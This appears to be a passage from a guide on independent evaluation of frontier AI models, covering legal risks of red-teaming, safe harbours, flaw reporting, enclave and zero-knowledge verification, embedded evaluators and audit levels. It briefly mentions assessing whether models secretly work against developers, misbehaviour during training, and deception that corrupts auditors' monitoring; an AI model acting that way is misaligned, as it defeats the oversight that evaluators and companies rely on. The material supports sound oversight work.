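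| Closing an account | If the user breaks the rules, or the use could harm OpenAI or anyone else | At any time, without notice |

The ban on getting past safeguards causes researchers the most trouble, because an expert can't find out how well a safeguard works without trying to get past it. Companies need this ban to act against people who want a model's help with a crime, but neither it nor the other ban makes an exception for research.

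The ban on automated queries limits experts less, because an expert who needs thousands of answers can pay to use the programming interface. OpenAI's *Business Terms* allow customers to extract data in the ways the interface permits. However, switching contracts does not remove the other restrictions. OpenAI's services agreement for businesses also forbids reverse engineering, and the company's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same bans on reverse engineering and automatic extraction as the American version.

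Anthropic also forbids any use that it reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, the clause could cover an accurate test that embarrasses the company. Anthropic may never have used it this way, but a cautious university lawyer would notice it. The company also gives users its rights in Claude's answers only if they comply with the terms, so a researcher who broke a rule to get a result might not own the answers that prove it.

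Another clause lets Anthropic train on conversations that it flags for safety review, even if the user has opted out of having them used for training. Questions about dangerous subjects are likely to be flagged. If an expert repeats them on a later model, a better score may mean only that the model has learned those questions.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that in early 2024 the terms of Google, Meta, Midjourney and other companies also prohibited many of the tests that had revealed faults in AI models.

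### Losing the account

The most likely penalty is a closed account, since the company can impose it without going to court. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Such suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars because the company gave no refunds, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

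Losing an account can also end a scientist's unrelated projects that depend on the same model. Colleagues told Longpre and his co-authors that they sometimes chose milder subjects for this reason, or showed sensitive findings only to people they knew. These were informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with safety research, so they can't show how many others decided against it.

A suspended user can appeal, but at OpenAI the appeal goes to the company's own support team.

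### Breach of contract

A company could also sue an expert for breaking its terms. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate for a loss, and a few hundred test prompts cost the company very little. A legal dispute could still be ruinous for an individual, whatever the result. OpenAI's terms require private arbitration for most disputes, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. Either side can still ask a court to stop abuse of the service.

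Anthropic's terms look riskier for individuals than OpenAI's. Users must cover Anthropic's losses from any breach or "alleged breach", including reasonable legal fees, with no upper limit. Anthropic limits its own liability to $100 or the user's last six months of fees, whichever is greater. OpenAI requires only businesses and organisations to cover its losses, and only for claims brought by third parties. Some courts might refuse to enforce Anthropic's requirement against a consumer, but an expert would have to pay a lawyer to find out whether it applied to them.

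### Computer-fraud law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. A company could argue that an expert who gets a model to answer a forbidden question has exceeded that access. Longpre and colleagues think the legal position is complicated. The expert has a valid account and has only typed text into it, which is very different from breaking into a server.

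The New York Times tested ChatGPT to produce evidence for its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. When OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, it alleged that this testing was hacking. OpenAI had more reason to attack the newspaper's methods than a university researcher's, because the newspaper was suing it. But a researcher who reads about the case can't be sure that OpenAI would treat them differently.

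Many violations of the Act are also crimes. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer seek charges over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy reduces the risk of prosecution but doesn't prevent a company from suing. It also defines such research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", so it may not cover an expert who tests whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women.

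### The request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Copyright protects software, so a company might argue that its login controls or filters are such measures. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and security researchers already have one. In the round that ended in October 2024, AI researchers asked for an exemption for "trustworthiness" research, such as tests for biased or sexually explicit answers.

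NTIA, a federal agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported enabling the research. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) argued in a letter to the Office that the law was very likely discouraging research, since so many people had signed an open letter in favour of legal protection.

The U.S. Copyright Office refused the exemption. Petitioners must show by a preponderance of the evidence that they meet the conditions, which include harm to lawful uses of copyrighted works (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* reports that there was too little evidence that section 1201 had significantly deterred this research. The head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, instead blamed "third-party control of online platforms" (quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*) and suggested that legislators or another agency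 might be better placed to deal with the problem. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said that the Office had made no judgement about the policy behind the research.

Some supporters of the exemption were pleased with the Office's reasoning. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, had wanted the Office to confirm that common techniques for this research do not violate section 1201, and believed the Office had done so. If the Council is right, researchers who use those techniques don't need an exemption. But they would be relying on the Office's explanation of why it refused one, which is weaker protection than an exemption and might not persuade a judge.

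Perlmutter's main point seems right. An exemption would have removed one ground for a lawsuit, but it couldn't have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account. The next round of exemption decisions is due in 2027 on the usual schedule.

### Promises not to punish researchers

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies voluntarily offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its model in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. It treats their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claim under section 1201, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. Under the technical safe harbour, the company tries not to penalise researchers' accounts, offers a transparent appeal, and restores any account it closed by mistake.

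In return, researchers agree to test only the systems the company has included, report flaws promptly, avoid disrupting the service, and stop if they come across other people's private data. They also keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

A safe harbour gives researchers little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves, and their safe harbours covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. OpenAI had added research on model safety to its own safe harbour after reading a draft of the proposal, but it was unclear how much the new wording covered. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre took their case to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, arguing that Congress encourages companies to protect security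 researchers but had done nothing similar for AI safety research.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard text called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations that adopt it authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems. HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research, described in its *Safe Harbor*, tells both sides to settle disagreements about good faith by looking at common practice among security researchers, which is fairer than letting the company being tested decide. The new text protects researchers only if the organisation has adopted it, so an expert should check the company's policy and save a dated copy before testing. The European Union's code of practice also gives evaluators some protection.

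No company can promise immunity from criminal law. Some content, such as sexual images of children, can be illegal to generate or possess even for research, so experts should not test for it without specific legal authority.

### Bug bounties and access programmes

A bug bounty pays people who report faults to the company. OpenAI invites reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws", and its bounty, run through the platform Bugcrowd, focuses on security problems in ChatGPT and the programming interface. Google's bounty includes its AI products. Anthropic accepts security reports through HackerOne and has a separate bounty for model safety. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety bounty is open only to people Anthropic invites.

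These programmes cover less than an outside expert might expect. Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. Bounty programmes often exclude bias and misinformation. Longpre and colleagues report that Piao, Li and Woods, who studied AI companies' policies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), found that many companies had no clearly defined channel for reports.

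A bounty programme can also restrict what participants publish. The security programmes of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all give participants some way to publish their findings, while OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content gives none. But a company that offers this can still require participants to stay silent until it agrees to publication. An expert who joins could therefore take on a duty of silence that other customers don't have, so the publication rule is worth reading first.

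Researcher access programmes offer free credits or deeper access to a released model. In 2024 applicants complained that some companies never told them they had been rejected, and many believed that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. These programmes can support useful work, but the company again chooses who does it.

### Reporting a flaw, step by step

Longpre, Zhu and their co-authors compared twelve forms for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had 7 fields, and the one from MITRE, an American non-profit, had 53. Only three of the twelve allowed anonymous reports. Someone who found the same flaw in several companies' models would have to fill in a different form for each.

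They built FLARE-AI to replace this with a single report, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It accepts reports of any flaw, which they define as conditions or behaviour that allow a system to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. People can report a flaw before it causes harm, and the harm need not be intentional.

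Suppose a librarian notices that two companies' chatbots sometimes drop the word "not" when they summarise notices in Welsh. "The library is not open on Monday" becomes "the library is open on Monday". She gives both chatbots the same 200 notices. The first reverses the meaning of 24 notices, and the second reverses the meaning of 9.

The form begins with three questions. She answers that the flaw has not caused harm, that someone with bad intentions could not make much use of it, and that it does not involve child sexual abuse material. If she had answered yes to the third, the form would have stopped and directed her to the proper authorities. Her answers make this a hazard report, so she can skip the questions about attackers.

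| Part of the report | What the librarian enters |
|---|---|
| System | Both chatbots, with the model version, and whether she used the website or the programming interface |
| Description | Summaries of Welsh notices sometimes leave out "not" |
| Evidence | All 400 summaries, with the 33 errors marked |
| How to reproduce it | The 200 notices and the exact request |
| Who is affected | Welsh speakers who rely on the summaries |
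| Policy | The implicit expectation that a summary keeps the meaning of the original |
| Plan to publish | In 30 days |

Only six fields are compulsory, though a full report can have up to thirty. Developers told the FLARE-AI team that they need to know the model's version and how the user accessed it, because the same model can behave differently in different products. They also want to know when the reporter plans to publish, so that they can decide what to fix first. Only two of the twelve existing forms included a question about publication plans, Google's and that of CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws.

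The librarian can download the finished report and send it herself, or let FLARE-AI send it to the recipients she selects. She chooses the developers and AVID, a public database of AI failures. If the flaw had been a security problem, she could have added CERT. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy. The report is in a format that computers can read, so each recipient can load it into its own system.

The first company corrects the fault in two weeks, but the second never replies. On the thirtieth day, the librarian publishes her notices and results, and says which company has responded. Neither company can delay her, because she agreed to nothing beyond their terms of service. FLARE-AI can't make the second company act, but that company's customers now know about the problem.

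The second company might instead have replied that occasional errors are normal and that this was not a flaw. At a public testing event at the DEF CON hacking conference, an independent panel settled such disputes. FLARE-AI has no panel, and adding one would be useful because the librarian and the company could otherwise argue indefinitely about what counts as a flaw.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that would distribute reports of flaws by subject. For example, a company could subscribe to reports about its own model, and a government agency to those about cybersecurity. A tester would then not have to guess who else might have the same problem. There is little evidence that AI companies share reports with competitors, even when their models probably have the same weakness.

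Several organisations have agreed to receive reports from FLARE-AI. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had already found, which helped the team correct confusing questions. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them sooner.

### Would open permission protect abusers?

Companies have two serious objections to giving everyone permission to test their models. Someone who wants a dangerous answer could claim to be a researcher, and an honest researcher could publish something that helps criminals.

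Longpre and colleagues answer the first objection in their safe-harbour paper by making protection depend on conduct. A company could still sue people who break the disclosure rules or the law. This works well for the legal safe harbour, because the company gives up only its right to sue people who behaved well. It works less well for accounts. If a company leaves an account open while it decides whether the user is honest, the user may get the dangerous answer in the meantime, and the company can't take it back. Fraudsters also look for such exceptions, and Anthropic says they have done so with its security research programmes.

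For the most dangerous subjects, a company has good reason to ask who a researcher is before giving access. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers and give them access through traceable keys, with the institution responsible for misuse. Meta has shared social media data in a similar way through the University of Michigan. Companies could still exclude institutions that criticize them, so they should not choose all the partners themselves. Most research doesn't need this much control. Studying biased job advice or a model's mistakes in Welsh, for example, isn't risky enough to justify a background check.

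Under staged disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw to the company before telling the public. This addresses much of the second objection, because the company has time to repair the flaw and the researcher can publish how often a safeguard failed without ever publishing how to defeat it. It does not address the first objection, because it applies only after someone has found a flaw and decided to report it.

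A 90-day delay also works only if the company can fix the flaw in that time. Some weaknesses affect many models, so a researcher who publishes when the first company is ready may expose the customers of the others. Copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded may never be fixed. In such cases the researcher should notify all the affected developers at the same time and may need to withhold the method permanently. But each additional recipient has a copy of the report that an attacker could steal. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not keeping a central store, but it can't protect the copies that recipients keep.

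None of this justifies keeping the existence of a flaw secret indefinitely. Criminals test models without permission, so if honest researchers obey a ban on such testing, criminals may be the only people outside the company who know where a model fails.

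## Ways to verify a claim without disclosing the secret

A confidentiality agreement relies on the expert's promise not to repeat what they saw. Some newer methods let an expert check a claim without seeing the secret. They work best for narrow questions that the company and the expert can write down beforehand. For broader questions, several companies have begun to let evaluators work inside their offices.

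### Fingerprints of models and documents

A cryptographic commitment lets a company commit to a fact now and reveal it later. The company runs a file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, and publishes the hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file, or find a second file with the same hash. When the company later shows the file to a checker, the checker hashes it and compares the result with the published hash. Changing a single weight in a model would produce a completely different hash.

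Short documents need extra protection. Suppose a company commits to the number of tests, out of 200, that its model failed. An outsider could hash all 201 possible answers and see which one matches. To prevent this, the company adds a long random number r to the message m before hashing:

c = H(r, m)

It publishes c and keeps r secret until it reveals m.

If a file matches a hash the company published earlier, the match proves that the company had that exact file at the time, but not that the file is accurate or complete. In the dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem, an earlier commitment to the list of conversations used in training would have shown that OpenAI had not edited the list afterwards, but not that the original list was complete. A company could also commit to ten forecasts and reveal only the one that came true, so checkers should ask for a public list of all its commitments.

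A company can commit to a large model by hashing it, which takes minutes on ordinary equipment. Programmers routinely use the same technique to check that a download is intact.

### Tests the company has not seen

A held-out test consists of questions that the company has never seen, so a model can't score well by memorising the answers. But an evaluator has to send the questions to the company's computers to test a closed model, so evaluators have had to rely on contracts and on promises that the company won't record their prompts. If the company sends its weights to the evaluator instead, it risks exposing its own secrets.

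Evaluators can also publish most of a test and hold out the rest. If a model scores much higher on the published questions than on equally hard held-out ones, the published ones were probably in its training data. But small held-out sets give imprecise results. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 7 percentage points for a score of 50 per cent on 50 questions, so a gap of 10 points could easily be chance, though a gap of 20 would be suspicious.

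Good test questions are expensive to write, and evaluators have to replace any that leak. Even if none leak, the test shows only how well the model does on questions of that kind.

### Running the evaluator's code in an enclave

A secure enclave can run an evaluation without revealing the evaluator's questions to the company or the model's weights to the evaluator. The enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The processor contains a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. When the enclave starts, the processor measures the software inside it and signs the measurements with this key. Outsiders can check the signature to find out exactly which software is running, a process called remote attestation.

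*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a model when its owner and the auditor don't trust each other. The test runs in an enclave, an isolated computing environment. The enclave creates an encryption key, and the chip's signature proves that the key came from inside the enclave. The company encrypts its weights with this key and uploads them, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions. The enclave hashes all of these and runs the test. It then releases one overall result with a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes, and adds the statement to a public log.

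A reader then knows that a model with a certain fingerprint got a certain score on a certain test, but still has to trust the maker of the enclave hardware, which was Amazon in this prototype. Researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which to trust. However, a flaw in any of them could then leak the weights.

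Their prototype tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. It ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues report this increase as two separate factors. The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor without one, which cost 21.7 times as much as the graphics chip. The model in the enclave scored 51.4 per cent on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version, so an audit of a compressed copy is only an approximate guide to the original.

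Graphics chips with built-in enclaves should add much less overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expect them to reduce the total overhead to about five times. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, cites a slowdown of less than 5 per cent for the chips alone. Neither figure comes from a frontier model, which has to run on many chips at once.

Trask and colleagues describe a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this purpose, with staff from Anthropic and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. In place of real secrets, they used GPT-2, an old and very small public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. A researcher wrote the test using fabricated copies of both. The two organisations then read and approved the code, and an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip ran it. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which transferring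 the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds. Most of the time went on reaching agreement, even though everyone was on the same call and no real secrets were at stake.

Google DeepMind had tried the method with real secrets on both sides by August 2026, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own prompts. The testers couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

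This is an advance on the 2024 pilot, but Flash-Lite is among the smallest models in Google's range. The enclave also ran on Google's own cloud, so the testers had to trust the enclave to block Google's access to machines that Google runs. OpenMined, which lists Google among its early funders, is now also working with the US standards agency NIST on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data.

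### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you want to prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. Your friend shows you the balls, puts them behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether they were swapped, and you both repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and your chance of being right every time would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

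South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used proofs of this kind for AI models. A zkSNARK replaces the repeated questions with one short file that anyone can check. The company commits to its weights, turns the model's calculations on the test into a large set of equations, and produces a proof that the equations hold. In effect, the proof establishes this statement:

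There are weights w such that H(w) = c, and the model with weights w scores s on test D.

With South and colleagues' method, the reader has to trust the mathematics and the software, but not a chip maker. However, the method uses public test questions, so a company could train a model on the answers and then give a valid proof of its high score. To prevent this, the company should commit to its weights before anyone chooses the questions.

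The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. South and colleagues demonstrated the method on a sample of real models, but Schnabl and colleagues describe it as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach. An enclave is therefore more practical for a large language model, at least when both sides can agree on a chip maker.

### A neuroscientist's experiment, from start to finish

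Suppose a neuroscientist tries a version of the local-global test that Dehaene and Naccache suggested for Claude. She shows a model hundreds of five-word sequences, most of which follow one pattern, such as "red red red red blue". The last word breaks the pattern within the sequence, but the model should come to expect it. An occasional "red red red red red" breaks the larger pattern across sequences. She predicts that the model's early layers will respond only to the first kind of break, and its middle layers to both.

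1. The company publishes the hash of the weights of a named version of its model.
2. The neuroscientist writes her analysis and tries it out on an open-weight model. She records her prediction, her rules for excluding data and the twelve numbers that will leave the enclave. These are the average response to each kind of break in the early, middle and late layers, and the standard error of each average.
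3. She generates the sequences at random, then registers a hash of the sequences, the plan and the code.
4. The company reads her code, but not the sequences, to confirm that it releases only the twelve numbers. An engineer she trusts reads the company's software for loading the model and extracting its activations.
5. Both sides check the chip's signature and upload their encrypted files.
6. The enclave hashes the weights and stops if the result differs from the hash in step 1. Otherwise it runs the analysis.
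7. The enclave sends the twelve numbers, rounded to two decimal places, to both sides and to a public log, with a signed statement of what it ran. It then erases its memory.
8. The neuroscientist publishes her plan, code and sequences, so that anyone can check them against the hash she registered.

If the average response to the larger pattern in the middle layers is 0.42, with a standard error of 0.10, her prediction is well supported. If it is 0.04, the prediction has failed, and neither she nor the company can hide the result.

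The company reveals very little. Twelve numbers of this size carry fewer than 100 bits of information, while even the compressed model in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype takes up about 32 billion bits. But step 4 could be difficult, because code that reads activations has to refer to the model's layers. In the 2024 pilot, the researcher could see the whole architecture, and Trask and colleagues list hiding it as an unsolved problem. The company could supply software that returns activations without revealing the architecture, but an independent party would then have to confirm that the activations are real.

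| Form of cheating | Does the procedure stop it? |
|---|---|
| The company changes the numbers afterwards | Yes, because the signature would no longer match |
| The company substitutes another model during the test | Yes, because the hash would differ |
| The company trains the model on the sequences | Yes, because it committed to the weights before they existed |
| The neuroscientist changes her prediction after seeing the results | Yes, because she registered it |
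| The company's software returns false activations | Only if an independent engineer finds the fault |
| The company tries similar tests on several versions and commits to the one it likes best | No |
| The company commits to a different model from the one its customers use | No |

The last problem is the most serious for anyone who wants to know about the product. The neuroscientist could send the same prompts to the public version and compare its answers with those from the enclave. Large differences would be suspicious, but the product's filters and standing instructions could also cause them.

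Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public model in an enclave too. Each customer's answer would come with a signed statement that the model that produced it had the same hash as the audited model. This would close the gap, but the company would have to serve all its customers that way. Anthropic and the security firm Irregular have published a paper on running models in such hardware, mainly to protect weights and users' data.

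The procedure also can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for. An enclave would return a correct answer to the neuroscientist's question even if the company's files contained a much more worrying result.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

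Anthropic had METR's team in place by 15 October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six researchers have company computers, office space and the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk evaluators. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for competitors could leak the architecture, but says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

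Anthropic's other arrangements are more limited. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, which Accenture owns, is to work on model evaluations and adversarial testing. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face.

METR published reviews of two other sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. The reviews may not be the embedded team's work, since METR had been reviewing such reports for a year before it had this access.

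OpenAI's four assessors, appointed in November, have narrower assignments, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz describe.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | One training run in the first phase, less than METR had proposed |
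| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

The assessors can see material that outsiders almost never get, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But they have no access to Slack, where employees discuss their work, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from misunderstandings but also gives the company some control over testimony that might embarrass it. Apollo can, however, tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

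Mowshowitz points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first task on Amodei's list. Three safety researchers also said that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise and makes it easy to hide things. OpenAI had recently dismissed them, so they may have a grievance, but they had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation and know how OpenAI deals with outside investigators. Judging by the published terms, they are right about the promise, because a project of six weeks or four months on an agreed subject is a useful audit but doesn't provide continuing access like an employee's.

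### Continuing access and dependence

An evaluator who stays for months can notice a missing record, ask the person who should have kept it and see whether the company corrects the problem. But the evaluator may also come to like the staff, adopt their assumptions and worry about losing access. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and can decide not to invite them back.

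Government evaluators also depend on companies' permission. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without giving the UK AI Security Institute early access, though comparable American organisations received it. TNW had not verified the report when it published *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, and Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision. In April, the institute had published an evaluation of an earlier Mythos model.

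Evaluators may also depend on the companies they assess for money. METR, which accepts no payment for its assessments, announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably survive if a company ended their relationship. Anthropic says evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they assess. Accenture's business ties to Anthropic are hard to reconcile with that standard.

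METR's record so far gives some reason for confidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its objections included the size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This one case shows that an evaluator can criticise Anthropic in public and be invited back, but it doesn't show how a company would react to a finding that delayed a major product.

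Evaluators with this much access also become targets for thieves. METR reported two security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a similar theft from an embedded team could expose far more. Companies therefore have a fair reason to insist that evaluators use company computers and offices, as METR's team at Anthropic already does.

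Fixed terms, yearly replacement of some of the team, and letting someone other than the company choose the evaluators would each reduce the risk of dependence. Amodei (2026) has since proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation include embedded evaluators, which could make their access depend less on a company's goodwill.

Embedded evaluators could also solve the main problem with the neuroscientist's experiment, which is that she can't tell from outside whether the model with the published fingerprint is the one customers use. An evaluator with access to the company's servers could hash the weights running there on days the evaluator picks, compare the result with the fingerprint, and publish only whether they matched.

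## How far to trust a report whose evidence is secret

Outside experts who have seen confidential material can usually publish their conclusion but not all the evidence for it, so readers can't repeat the analysis. They can still find out how the company and the experts arranged the work. The arrangement affects how likely the experts were to find a fault and how likely the public was to hear about it.

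### Seven questions about any report

1. What exactly did the experts conclude? "We found no evidence that the model can help with a cyberattack" is a much weaker claim than "The model cannot help with a cyberattack".
2. Who chose the experts, and who pays them? It is a good sign if the experts have criticised the company before, and a bad one if they do other business with it.
3. Which version of the model did they examine, and with which filters, tools and standing instructions? A finding may not apply to what customers use.
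4. How long did the experts have, and what could they see? A few weeks of sending prompts can't show that the company follows its own safety rules.
5. Who ran the tests and selected the records? Even genuine records can be an unrepresentative selection.
6. What did the company remove? The most useful reports mark each removal in the text, give the reason for it, and explain whether the missing material affected the conclusion.
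7. Who could stop publication, and how many other evaluations did the company commission? Readers can sometimes find out who had a veto, but they rarely know about the other evaluations.

Adding the answers up into a single score would be a mistake, because they matter more for some conclusions than for others. For example, a company's right to block a report is a reason to be cautious about a favourable report, but not a reason to doubt a serious criticism that the company let the experts publish.

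### What evaluation reports leave out

Many reports don't answer these questions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report include a structured account of six aspects of its context. For each aspect, evaluators would justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The team drew the six aspects from 25 earlier papers and interviewed ten specialists about them. They then scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive).

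| Subject | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| What access, time and computing power they had | 0.35 |
| How the company chose and paid them, and their conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

Only three of the 20 reports gave any details about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details mostly concerned people hired to provide a human score for comparison. None explained what change to the model would make the results out of date. METR's three reports in the sample all scored zero for the last subject in the table. Its later reports, which describe who could review or approve the text, would presumably score higher.

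Google's paper on its own Gemini 1.5 models had the highest average score, 1.44. Staufer and colleagues measured how much a report disclosed, not how independent the evaluators were or how well they did the work. An evaluator could get full marks on the subject of review by admitting that nobody had reviewed the report and explaining why.

Some gaps arise because evaluators are short of time or believe the technical details are enough, so a missing answer is weak evidence that a company interfered. But readers shouldn't assume a safeguard existed if nobody mentions it.

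### Matching the conclusion to the depth of the work

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage of AVERI and more than forty co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Typical work | Problems it can reveal | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months with a programming interface and some company documents | Dangers that standard tests bring out | Differences between the documents and what staff do, and anything the company hides |
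| AAL-2 | Several months with partial access to the model's internals, company records and staff | Carelessness, and favourable results picked from a larger set | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years with white-box access to all models and the right to examine anything | Most concealment | Deception that also corrupts the auditors' monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, including tests of hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

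Brundage and his co-authors estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 might cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the best existing practice and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies.

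A reader can use the levels to spot a conclusion that the evaluator's work doesn't support. After three weeks of AAL-1 testing, an evaluator can report finding no evidence of a certain ability. The evaluator would need the records and interviews of AAL-2 to state that the company followed its own rules before a release.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also warns against "abstraction errors", in which people treat a correct finding about one part of a company as true of the whole company. An audit can show that the public version of a model is well controlled but miss a riskier version that only employees use. According to METR, about 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI said it had not intended for its products, so an audit of the products would not have covered that model.

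The levels are still only a proposal. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations would benefit from demand for deeper audits. Nobody has yet measured how often an AAL-2 audit finds a fault that an AAL-1 audit misses.

### How selection weakens a clean report

In this invented example, 20 per cent of new models have a certain dangerous fault. An evaluator finds the fault in 70 per cent of the models that have it and raises a false alarm about 5 per cent of the others. A report is clean if the evaluator finds no fault.

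Out of 1,000 models, 200 are unsafe, and the evaluator misses the fault in 60 of them. The other 800 are safe, and 760 of these get a clean report. If the evaluator is certain to publish, the chance that a model with a clean report is unsafe is therefore:

P(unsafe | clean) = 60 / (60 + 760) ≈ 7%

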